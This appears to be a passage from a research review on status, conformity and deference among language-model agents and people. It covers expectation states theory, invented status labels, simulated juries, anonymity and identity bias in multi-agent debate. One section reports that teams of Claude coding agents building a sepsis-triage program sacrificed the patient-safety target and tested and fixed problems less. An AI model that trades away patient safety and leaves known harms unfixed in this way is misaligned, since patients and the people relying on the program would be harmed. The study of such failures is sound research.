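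These influences may also depend on one another. In *Status, Numbers and Influence*, Melamed and Savage (2013) argue that disagreement makes people uncertain, and that they use status to decide whose opinion is better. In the experiments reported in *Status, Faction Sizes, and Social Influence* (2016), status affected people most when the distribution of opinions reduced their uncertainty least. Status should therefore matter more in an evenly divided group than against a unanimous majority. Soffer and colleagues found that a credential had large effects even when the majority was unanimous, but did not test whether the effects would be larger in a divided group.

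Agents that share a status persona have both a shared identity and equal status, so an experiment needs separate labels to distinguish the effects of the two. In *Effects of Group Status and Identity Alignment on Social Influence*, Beavan (2024) separated status from identity by giving people high- and low-status partners from their own and other groups. Participants who identified strongly with their group were influenced more by its members, whatever the group's status.

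For language models, occupation could provide the status difference, with "surgeon" and "porter" as before, and an arbitrary colour could provide the shared identity. Several peers would answer each question, and either all, two thirds or half of them would disagree with the agent. If occupation is coded as 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a porter, and colour as 1 if it matches, a first analysis could estimate:

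Conformity = *b* + *s* × (peers' occupation) − *r* × (agent's occupation) + *g* × (same colour) + *n* × (share of peers who disagree)

Expectation states theory predicts that *s* and *r* are positive and about equal, and that *g* is zero. Social identity theory predicts a positive *g*. If only majority pressure matters, *n* is positive and *s*, *r* and *g* are zero. If porters yield to other porters, and surgeons to other surgeons, more than the formula predicts, occupation is also working as a shared identity. Comparing the effect of occupation across the three splits would test whether status matters most in a divided group.

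Peers who agree with the agent should have the same labels as those who disagree. Otherwise, a contrast like the one between the credentialed majority and its lone opponent could distort the estimate of *n*. The agent's first answer should be correct in half the trials, so that the experiment measures both helpful and harmful changes. The researchers should also have each agent reconsider its answer alone, as Hao and colleagues did.

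## Whether a status order can form without interactional history

Every experiment so far begins with a label that already has a meaning. Among people, words like "captain" and "man" got their meaning from a long series of encounters, and each new encounter adds to it. A language model has been trained on text about such encounters but has had none of its own. Status can carry over to models only if text can replace that experience, whereas models that merely follow instructions about rank need neither the experience nor a replacement for it.

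Human status orders depend on two kinds of history. People learn over a lifetime which kinds of people others treat as competent, and they learn from a group's conversation who leads and who follows in that group.

### How encounters create a status belief

Status construction theory, which the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway proposed in 1991, explains how a difference that nobody ranks can become a status characteristic. For example, a region might have two accents, coastal and inland, that people notice but don't rank. The theory also requires that speakers of one accent have more resources on average. If 70% of coastal speakers and 30% of inland speakers are rich, and coastal and inland speakers are paired at random to work on a problem, the coastal speaker will be the only rich one in 49% of pairs and the inland speaker in 9%. In the other 42%, both will be rich or both will be poor.

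People tend to expect more competence from someone with more resources, so in the unequal pairs the richer partner usually speaks more and prevails more often. Both partners notice the accents and come to associate accent with influence. Some encounters link influence to the inland accent, but those that link it to the coastal accent are about five times as common. Eventually people expect more competence from coastal speakers, even poor ones. Inland speakers come to share this belief, though people may find them more likeable.

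The belief then spreads through behaviour. *Creating and spreading status beliefs* (Ridgeway and Erickson, 2000) found that people who hold a status belief can "teach" it to a partner by treating the partner according to it. Agreement within the encounter also seems to matter. In an experiment reported in *Consensus and the Creation of Status Beliefs* (Ridgeway and Correll, 2006), even slight challenges to the order of influence weakened the beliefs it created.

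*How easily does a social difference become a status distinction?* (2009) reports that men and women formed equally strong status beliefs after only two encounters, but only men acted on the new beliefs in their next encounters. Women were just as likely as men to act on an established status distinction. This may be because women face greater social risks if they claim an advantage that others may not recognise.

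### An invented label

*Constructing Stability* (Bianchi and Walker, 2026) tested how well a new status characteristic survives a change of task and partner. The researchers gave 100 female students a sham test of taste in paintings and randomly labelled each student "S2" or "Q2". The students then learned that S2 people had done well on an exercise about surviving on the moon and that Q2 people had done badly, and saw results from four earlier pairs as examples. Each student next did two tasks, each with a different partner who had the other label. One task was judging black and white rectangles, and the other was matching words in an invented language.

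| Share of disagreements in which students kept their answer | First task | Second task, new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Student is S2, partner is Q2 | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| Student is Q2, partner is S2 | 49.4% | 63.5% |
| Gap | 29.2 points | 17.9 points |

These figures average the two orders in which students did the tasks. The label still had a large effect on the second task, but the gap shrank by more than a third, mostly because Q2 students stuck with their own answers more often. Bianchi and Walker excluded 34 of their 134 participants, a common practice in this setting that could inflate the effect.

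The students in this experiment learned what the label meant from a briefing about strangers, so the experiment did not test Ridgeway's account. It is more relevant to language models for the same reason, because it shows that people can learn which state of a characteristic is the better one without any encounters of their own. However, the students had practised all their lives how to behave towards someone who seems more competent, so they did not have to learn this from the briefing.

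The students also thought most people would see a much larger difference in competence between S2s and Q2s than they saw themselves. On a scale from 1 (competent) to 7 (incompetent), they expected most people to rate S2s at 2.35 and Q2s at 4.50, while their own ratings were 2.95 and 3.51. If deference depends largely on what people think others believe, models are well placed to learn it, because written text contains a lot of information about what most people believe.

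### How a group confirms its own ranking

In the five-step theory described earlier, expectations lead to behaviour. *Participation in Heterogeneous and Homogeneous Groups* (Fişek, Berger and Norman, 1991) added that behaviour also leads to expectations. Suppose Ana makes a suggestion and Ben accepts it, then Ben disagrees with her and backs down. It takes several such exchanges for the members to recognise a pattern they associate with leaders and followers, and to infer that Ana is better at the task. They then ask for her views more often and judge them more favourably, which produces more exchanges of the same kind.

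This addition lets one theory cover both cases that the research began with. In Bales's groups of strangers with equal standing, behaviour patterns were the only basis for expectations, so a ranking took time to appear. In the bomber crews, rank shaped the first exchanges, and the resulting patterns usually confirmed it. Fişek and colleagues built a model of how much each member participates and compared it with data from both kinds of group.

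The theory therefore predicts that if members differ in status from the start, a gap in influence should appear almost at once and persist. If they start as equals, the gap should begin near zero, grow and then level off.

### What text can and cannot supply

An instance of a language model usually starts a discussion with no memory of earlier ones. If it defers to an incompetent group member, it won't remember the mistake in later discussions, and if it talks over an expert, the other members won't hold that against it the next time. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast. People respond to an experiment through memory, emotion, incentives and social experience, among other things, while a model's answers come from its training, its prompt and the way it generates text.

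Even so, text may provide enough interactional history for a status order to form. Novels, plays, interviews and minutes of meetings contain far more encounters between people of unequal status than anyone could have in a lifetime. As argued earlier, a model that predicts such scenes accurately has to reproduce the deference in them, so it can learn the behaviour from text as well as the belief. In Vijjini and colleagues' study, higher-ranking agents said "we" more often than their partners, a habit they had apparently picked up even though few texts describe it explicitly.

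The opposing view is that models have learned how people describe status but not the habit of acting on it. Several earlier results fit this view. Teams of agents often compromised with a member they knew to be the expert instead of deferring, and GLM-5.2 rated people from richer regions as more competent but hardly favoured them for university places. The experiment with men and women shows that people, too, may hold a status belief without acting on it, but the suggested reason was social risk, which a model does not face. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, warn that a pattern familiar from human interaction may come from a different process when machines take part.

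In Qian and colleagues' leadership elections, agents given only the transcript of the human discussion, without the participants' profiles, did not recover the human groups' choices of leader. This may be because reading a discussion is a poor replacement for taking part in it. The agents also lacked personal information from the profiles that affected how willing each participant was to lead, and that a transcript could not fully replace.

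An experiment with invented labels could test whether models can learn deference from descriptions alone or need examples of it. Researchers would train one copy of a model on statements that S2 people are more capable than Q2 people, and another on dialogues in which Q2 speakers defer to S2 speakers and nobody comments on it. Both copies should defer to S2 agents on a new task if descriptions are enough, but only the second should if models need examples. Asking both copies how competent S2 people are would show whether the dialogues had also taught a belief about competence, as people learn such beliefs from how a partner treats them.

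### Whether gaps grow or fade

How a status gap changes during a conversation could show whether agents build up a history of their own. Two sets of earlier results allow a rough comparison:

| Gap in influence, in points | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.9 (5 turns) | 5.1 (15 turns) |
| Rank, GPT-5 | 2.9 (5 turns) | 2.8 (15 turns) |
| Race, GPT-4o | 1.7 (one round) | 9.0 (longer debate) |
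| Race, Gemini-1.5-Pro | 8.4 (one round) | 16.8 (longer debate) |
| Race, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4 (one round) | 15.0 (longer debate) |

In Vijjini and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the gaps for rank favour the higher-ranking agent. On Li and colleagues' science questions, the gaps for race favour the Black persona.

The gaps for rank hardly changed after five turns, and agreement with the authority in Choi and colleagues' study levelled off at about the same point. The theory predicts roughly this pattern for groups whose members differ in status from the start. A slight decline does not contradict the theory, because the gap between S2 and Q2 students also shrank when they moved to a second task.

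However, a persistent gap doesn't show that the agents' behaviour is confirming their expectations. A persona usually stays in an agent's prompt throughout the conversation, so the agent can respond to the label each time it writes. An agent that took no account of earlier turns would produce the same constant gap. Researchers could separate the two explanations by deleting the labels after five turns and leaving the conversation in place. If the gap persisted, the earlier exchanges would have to be sustaining it.

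The gaps for race are larger in the longer debates than in the single-round test, but this may not mean that the agents' exchanges amplify a small initial difference. Only one agent had a persona in the single-round test, while in the longer debates both had personas and wrote their own replies, which could have widened the gaps. Recording the gap after every round of the same debates would show whether it grows.

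### A running average as history

*Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) varied history and persona separately. The "spiral of silence" is the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's idea that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look even larger. In the experiment, 100 agents rated the same film one after another, from 1 to 10. Some agents saw the average of all earlier ratings, some had detailed personas, some had both and some had neither. Each sequence began with ten random ratings.

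| | Average of earlier ratings shown | No earlier ratings shown |
|---|---|---|
| **With personas** | Majority grows steadily until most agents agree | Opinions stay varied, with no trend |
| **Without personas** | Early majority becomes fixed almost at once | Nearly all agents give the film a positive rating |

The results in the table are for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a spiral needs both personas and history. A simpler description is that personas create disagreement and the average removes it. Without personas, agents disagreed little to begin with, so the majority had no room to grow. The share of agents on the majority side was flat in that condition, yet one of the two measures of trend was close to its maximum of 1, so that measure cannot distinguish a growing majority from an unchanging one.

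The experiment also lacks most of what makes interactional history important for status. The agents had no past encounters, and the average did not reveal who had given which rating, so no agent could gain a reputation. Each agent had to give a rating, so none could stay silent. The experiment suggests that an accidental early majority can determine what dozens of later agents say. With history alone, one example film kept a positive majority throughout and another kept a negative one, and Zhong and colleagues describe which side led at the start as random. The experiment does not test whether a particular agent can gain an accidental early advantage and keep it in the same way.

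Another result fits poorly with the idea that personas work as signs of expertise. Agents whose personas closely matched a film's content gave ratings closer to the earlier average. If such a match made an agent expect more of its own judgement, expectation states theory would predict more resistance to the group. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these agents were more confident, but confidence alone would not explain why they agreed with the others.

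### Groups in which few agents change their minds

Behaviour patterns can form only if someone defers to someone else. Zhu and colleagues recreated foreign policy experiments in which people had made decisions in groups, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. A separate GPT-4o agent played each participant, with a persona based on survey answers. In each round, the agents read the discussion so far and decided whether to contribute or pass. At the end, they answered privately.

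In the transcripts the researchers examined, agents rarely abandoned a position once they had stated it. One group of five had to choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving 600. Four agents preferred the certain option, citing their caution or conservatism, and the fifth preferred the gamble. After seven rounds, all five gave the answers they had started with. Leaders also rarely changed their judgement after hearing from advisers, even when the advisers had reshaped the proposal under discussion.

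If agents generally behave this way, a conversation gives them little basis for a ranking, because no agent builds a record of winning or yielding. But Zhu and colleagues drew this conclusion from selected transcripts and did not measure how often agents changed their minds. The prompts also told the agents to stay in character, so an agent playing a cautious person had a reason to remain cautious whatever the others said.

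The final answers suggest that agents were more divided on some topics than on others. In groups with a leader, the average variance of members' answers to the question about saving lives was 0.178, compared with 0.142 in matched human groups. On whether another country had acted with hostile intent, the average variance was 0.015 among agents and 0.036 among people. The agents may have agreed on hostile intent because they persuaded one another or because they held similar views from the start. Distinguishing these explanations would require the agents' answers from before the discussion.

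Other agents have the opposite problem. In 2024, Razan Baltaji and colleagues had agents represent different countries in a debate and compared what they said in the group with their private answers. Some agents gave up their opinions, apparently under pressure from the others, and some lost their assigned identity altogether, which is often called persona drift. Agents were less consistent when told to argue for their own opinions than when told to collaborate.

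Drift matters for status because a human reputation belongs to someone who remains recognisable over time. If the "surgeon" starts to sound like the "porter" halfway through a debate, the other agents cannot form stable expectations about either. Drift could also shrink a status gap over time even if the agents' expectations of surgeons had not changed. Researchers who measure gaps over many turns should therefore check that the agents still speak as their personas at the end.

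### Giving agents lasting relationships

Qi, Zhang and Yoon (2026), in *Agent Sociodrama*, gave agents something closer to a shared past. Each agent has a fixed persona, a changing mood and a separate attitude to every other agent. The attitude has a score from −1 to 1, a category (neutral, ally, rival or enemy) and a short list of remembered events. After each round, a language model outside the discussion updates these records, and each agent sees its own before it next speaks. Each agent also rates how urgently it wants to speak, and those with the highest ratings go first.

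The relationships changed in structured ways. Averaged over six models, the correlation between two agents' liking for each other ranged from 0.35 in a hospital ethics review to 0.91 in a negotiation over a solar farm. This looks more like friendship and rivalry than status. In a status order, the junior should expect more of the senior than the senior expects of the junior, so their expectations of each other should move in opposite directions.

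The framework also imposes some of the continuity that researchers would need to observe in the agents' own behavior. It tells an agent that a colleague is its rival, stores the reason and limits how much the score can change in one round. A relationship that lasts under these rules is weak evidence that agents would maintain one unaided. But the same design could help researchers study status if each record contained only what had happened and the agents drew their own conclusions about competence.

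### A test without labels

The most informative experiment would give agents a shared history of interaction and no other basis for a ranking. The agents would be copies of one model with identical prompts, except for arbitrary names such as Blue and Green, which the researchers would rotate between groups. They would work through a series of problems, remember earlier ones, and could speak or pass, as in Zhu and colleagues' groups. They would never learn which answers were correct. If they did, a lucky agent could build a good track record, which would give its partners a sound reason to follow it.

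Small differences in participation will arise by chance. If every turn were a coin toss between two agents, the busier one would take about 12 of the first 20 turns on average. If its early lead has no effect, that agent should take about 50% of later turns. In a simple model where an agent's chance of taking the next turn is proportional to one plus the number of turns it has already taken, its expected share would be 13 out of 22, or 59%. One pair of agents could not distinguish these cases, because the standard error over another 20 turns is about 11 percentage points, but 100 pairs would reduce it to about 1 point.

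A lead that persists could still have a trivial cause. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so a transcript in which Blue usually speaks first may simply lead to another in which Blue speaks first. Three additions would help to tell this apart from a status order:

- **Erased memory.** Some groups would start every problem with no record of the earlier ones. If the same agent still led, the cause could not be their shared history.
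- **Exchanged histories.** Halfway through, the researchers would swap the names Blue and Green in every agent's memory. If the agent that had followed began to lead, the remembered behaviour would be responsible, since the agents are otherwise identical.
- **A new task.** The group would move from, say, logic puzzles to judging film reviews, with a different format and a random speaking order. The agents would also privately estimate how well each member will do.

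If expectations of competence have formed, the early leader should receive higher estimates of competence on the new task and win more disagreements there, even when it does not speak first. The experiment with S2 and Q2 labels is a rough guide to what to expect from people. About 60% of the gap in influence remained after the task and partner changed. Those labels came with an explicit claim about ability, however, so a ranking formed through conversation alone might carry over less.

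If a ranking appears only when models have memory, follows their histories when those are exchanged, and persists when the task changes, that would show that models can form a status order from their own interactions. If no ranking appears, models might still respond to "captain" or "expert" as people do, but they would be relying on a history of human interactions recorded in text.

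## What status cues do to group decisions, and how to limit them

Some groups of language models do work, such as answering medical questions or writing code, and others stand in for people, as in a simulated jury. The same response to a label can be good in one kind of group and bad in the other. In Qian and colleagues' elections, for example, GPT-4.1 mini did not reproduce people's preference for male leaders. That may be welcome in a system that has to pick a leader, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to predict how people vote.

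### When a label decides the answer

In a working system, a wrong answer could prevail because of who gave it. Accuracy in Li and colleagues' pairs differed by up to 17 points depending on which label went with the correct answer.

A label can lower accuracy even if it favours right and wrong answers equally often. Suppose two agents disagree, one of them is right, and they settle on the right answer 70% of the time when they judge only the arguments. If a label decides 30% of these disagreements, and the agent it favours is right in half of them, the right answer prevails in 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% of cases. The label would not lower accuracy if the agents could not tell good arguments from bad ones.

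### Simulated juries

Companies already sell simulated jurors to trial lawyers, so an inaccurate simulation could affect how someone is defended. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, compared simulated jurors with about 1,200 human mock jurors. Each person read about a robbery trial that included a co-defendant's confession, worded in one of four ways, and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find the defendant guilty. The researchers then gave three models each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked for that person's rating.

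| Model | Average size of error | Average error, counting direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

People's own ratings differed from the human average by 2.03 points. Predicting that average for every juror, without using the profiles, would therefore have been more accurate than any of the three models. Claude underrated the confession for every ethnic group, by between 1.96 points (Hispanic jurors) and 2.57 points (Asian jurors), so most of its error had little to do with the personas.

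When the confession named the defendant, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 Black jurors, all 33 jurors whose education ended with a high school diploma, and all 64 who earned between $50,000 and $74,999. The model may have given almost everyone a 9, which is a simpler explanation than Harrington and Stillwell's conclusion that identity was dictating the answer. Either way, it erased differences among people, and researchers can't learn whose opinion would prevail from a panel whose members all start with the same one.

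*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) found larger differences between simulated jurors. Twenty models played jurors of varied ideology in 500 invented criminal cases. They were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their juror's and more lenient towards those with similar backgrounds. Wu notes that studies of human juries have found similar patterns, but no people judged these cases, so the models may have exaggerated the effect.

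The prompts may also have produced some of the differences. One example profile gives the juror's score on a scale from conservative to liberal and describes her as likely to emphasise defendants' rights. A model that then reaches a lenient verdict is partly following its prompt.

Unlike the jurors in the previous two studies, those in *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) talked to each other. They played the characters of the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. In 17 of 18 runs, the agents failed to reach a unanimous verdict. GPT-4o agents changed about one vote per run, even when instructed to update their position if a counter-argument was sound. With Llama 4 Scout, that instruction raised the average from two changes to six.

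Ersoz attributes the difference to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ in many other ways, and each condition had only three runs. A film is also a poor guide to real juries. The personas listed each juror's biases and main arguments, and in most runs a starting vote, which gave the agents a reason not to change position. Still, a lawyer could not use such a simulation to learn whether jurors in prestigious occupations would sway the others, because hardly any of the agents were swayed.

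### What worked with people

Expectation states theory holds that people combine what they know about each other's competence, so evidence that a lower-status member is good at something should offset the disadvantage of low status. *Modification of Interracial Interaction Disability* (Cohen and Roper, 1972) tested this with interracial groups of four junior high school boys. Earlier research had shown that white boys were much more likely to be active and influential in such groups.

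The researchers trained the Black boys to a high level of competence on two related tasks. Each group then played a game while the researchers measured who was active and influential. White boys still dominated unless the treatment had changed what both the Black and white boys expected of the Black boys. When the white boys had first learned from a Black teacher, the groups came close to equal status. In the strongest treatment, the researchers also explained how the training tasks were relevant to the game.

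The 1977 formulas show why spelling this out should matter. In the captain and sergeant example, being better at an unrelated skill only cancelled the sergeant's disadvantage. If both people believe that those who are better at the skill tend to be better at the task, the skill's paths shorten from 4 and 5 links to 3 and 4, and the same calculation puts the sergeant ahead by about 12 points. This is a prediction for one pair and one skill, not a measurement from Cohen and Roper's groups.

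Elizabeth Cohen and her colleagues later brought such treatments into ordinary lessons. Stanford University's *Complex Instruction* describes their method, in which small groups work on open-ended tasks and teachers watch for unequal participation. In one treatment, the teacher explains that a task needs many abilities and that nobody has all of them but everyone has some. In another, the teacher notices a low-status student doing something well and tells the group exactly what the student did and why it helps. *Producing Equal-Status Interaction in the Heterogeneous Classroom* (Cohen and Lotan, 1995) tested the two treatments in 13 elementary school classrooms and found that low-status students participated more where teachers used the treatments more.

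For a group of models, the closest equivalent is to give a lower-status agent a track record. Batra and colleagues' results suggest this could work, since a record affected all three of their models more than a professor's title did. As with the boys, both sides would need the information. If only the "porter" agent's prompt includes its record, the porter may keep its position more often, but the "surgeon" has no new reason to give that position more weight. The prompt should also explain how the record is relevant to the task.

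The teacher praised a student for something the student had really done well, but copies of one model have the same underlying ability, so inventing a superior record for the porter would replace one false cue with another. It would be honest to tell both agents that they are equally good.

The treatment would also have to be included in every new prompt. Goar and Sell designed studies to test whether people carry their experience of a more equal group into the next one, but a model instance without memory retains nothing from earlier groups.

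### Hiding who wrote what

Another approach is to remove the cue instead of countering it. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied what happens when agents cannot tell which answer is their own. They use "identity" to mean only whether an answer is the agent's own or a peer's, not gender, occupation or rank.

They describe debate as a process of updating beliefs. An agent has a score α for each possible answer and chooses each answer with a probability proportional to its score. After a round, it adds a weight *w*_self to the score of its own previous answer and *w*_peer to the score of its peer's. If the two disagreed, and S is the sum of all the updated scores, then:

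Conformity = (α_peer + *w*_peer) / S

Obstinacy = (α_self + *w*_self) / S

Conformity is the probability that the agent adopts its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the probability that it repeats its own. The difference between them is:

Δ = [(α_peer − α_self) + (*w*_peer − *w*_self)] / S

The α terms reflect what the agent already believed, and the *w* terms reflect bias towards one source. Hiding the labels should make the two weights equal, so comparing debates with and without labels isolates the bias. Choi, Zhu and Li call the result the Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC):

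IBC = Δ with labels − Δ without labels = (*w*_peer − *w*_self) / S

The last step assumes that hiding the labels changes how the weight is divided but not its total.

Suppose an agent's scores are 6 for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and 1 for everything else. With labels, it gives itself a weight of 1 and its peer a weight of 5, so S is 16, conformity is 8/16, obstinacy is 7/16 and Δ is 1/16. The agent is more likely to switch than to stay, although it believed its own answer twice as strongly as its peer's. Without labels, it gives each a weight of 3, so conformity is 6/16, obstinacy is 9/16 and Δ is −3/16. The IBC is the difference between the two Δ values, which is 4/16, or 0.25.

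In the main experiments, five copies of a model debated, and each saw one peer's answer. The usual prompt separated "your most recent opinion" from the other agent's, while the anonymous prompt listed both as agents' opinions, in random order. The IBC was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, so agents usually gave their peers' answers too much weight. The table shows the results on professional medicine questions.

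| Model | Δ with labels | Δ without labels | IBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.015 |

Identical agents should have no preference between the two answers once the labels are gone, so Δ should be close to zero. Llama's Δ was not close to zero, and this unexplained remainder accounts for about half of its IBC. Batra and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a text more weight when they labelled it as the model's own, which is the opposite bias. The direction of the bias may depend on the prompt.

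With Qwen2.5 32B, anonymity made agents less likely to change their answers, mainly when they were right. They gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but corrected a wrong answer only 14.9% less often. Together with the overall conformity rates, and ignoring cases in which both agents were wrong, these figures imply that agents who were right gave up their answers about 68% of the time with labels and 24% without, while agents who were wrong corrected theirs about 92% and 78% of the time. Without labels, agents therefore settled on the right answer in about three quarters of these disagreements, whether it was their own or their peer's.

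Even so, the groups' overall accuracy hardly changed. Choi, Zhu and Li argue that this is to be expected because hiding labels adds no new evidence. But their proof doesn't account for the quality of the arguments, and the Qwen figures suggest that quality matters. Perhaps the agents disagreed on too few questions for the improvement to affect many majority votes.

Anonymity may also reduce the effects of social personas, but this is an inference. To test it, researchers could replace *w*_peer with separate weights for a surgeon and a porter, and compare debates where partners can see these labels with debates where they can't. Choi, Zhu and Li gave agents occupations in one test on the medical questions. Anonymity reduced conformity to a "doctor" from 52.2% to 34.8% and to a general "assistant" from 64.3% to 42.9%. They conclude that anonymity did not reduce deference to the expert in particular.

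However, their published debate prompt omits the peer's occupation, so the agents may not have known which peer was the doctor. The percentages also exactly match 12 and 8 cases out of 23, and 9 and 6 out of 14, so the samples may have been very small.

### What anonymity costs

If agents really differ in ability, hiding who they are removes useful information. Suppose a specialist answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a generalist does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of questions. A pair that always follows the specialist is right 90% of the time. If the labels are hidden and the arguments don't help, the pair can only guess when its members disagree, and its accuracy falls to 80%. Naming the expert helped most of Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams on questions with a single correct answer.

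Anonymity may also fail to hide status. An agent that plays a manager still has "manager" in its own prompt, and its partner might respond to the resulting style, such as a habit of saying "we". The persona can also change how firmly the agent holds its position, as Tang and colleagues found with demographic labels that partners could not see. To prevent these effects, designers would have to remove the persona itself.

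Finally, a model may correct for a bias only when it can see the label. In Qian and colleagues' elections, Claude 3.5 Haiku elected men more often when agents had aliases than when their identities were visible. Male agents were still more willing to lead when names were hidden, but voters may no longer have had a reason to compensate for it. The experiment does not establish that this was the cause, but the result is a good reason to measure the effect of anonymity before relying on it.

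### When assigned rank helps

However, treating all agents alike can mean that nobody takes responsibility for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the single agents and the teams had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

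These goals were incompatible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient across all 100. With Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, teams sacrificed safety far more than single agents did, and the share of sepsis cases they caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower. Teams tested the complete program less often, and their agents were less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed missed cases.

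The researchers then tried several changes. The table gives the estimated gain over the ordinary team, across five Claude models.

| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

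The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap, so giving the duty to one agent seems to matter. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 76% of the lead's estimated effect.

This is evidence for the value of authority rather than status. The lead's instructions gave it a job and the authority to do it, and the benefit came largely from what agents then did. The same result could have occurred even if the other coders didn't think the lead was more competent.

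The lead alone worked unevenly on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and was more reliable when combined with the safety document. The safety score counts only the sepsis cases caught, so a program that treated everyone would get a perfect score. Srinivasan and colleagues treat a single agent's choices as the standard, and the lead moved teams closer to those choices, but this does not show that it improved the teams' judgement in general.

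### Choosing a remedy

When copies of one model answer questions together, an invented title is not evidence of ability. Designers can leave out such personas, hide which agent wrote which answer and vary the order of the answers. They can also tell agents to check the evidence before changing an answer, which prevented many harmful changes in Tang and Lin's experiment.

If the agents differ in ability because they run on different models or have different tools, anonymity would hide useful information. It is better to show every agent how accurate each one has been on similar questions, so that agents can give more weight to a reliable partner without relying on a title.

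If the danger is that nobody will act, one agent should have a specific duty and enough authority to carry it out. The prompt doesn't have to call that agent an expert or give it authority over other questions. For example, a safety lead may need the authority to stop the release of a faulty program, but that role doesn't make it more likely to be right about what caused the fault.

Designers can test any remedy by swapping the labels and rerunning the same cases. If the group's answers change more often than they do between runs with the same labels, the labels are still affecting the decision.

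Simulations need a different approach, because removing a bias that real people have would make them less accurate. They should reproduce how people respond to each other's identities, including how much people with the same characteristics differ. Harrington and Stillwell report that further training on their mock jurors' ratings made an open-weight model more accurate. But the jurors rated the evidence on their own, so their ratings don't show who would have persuaded whom. To simulate deliberation, researchers would need records of real group discussions that show who spoke, who changed their mind and what the members knew about one another.
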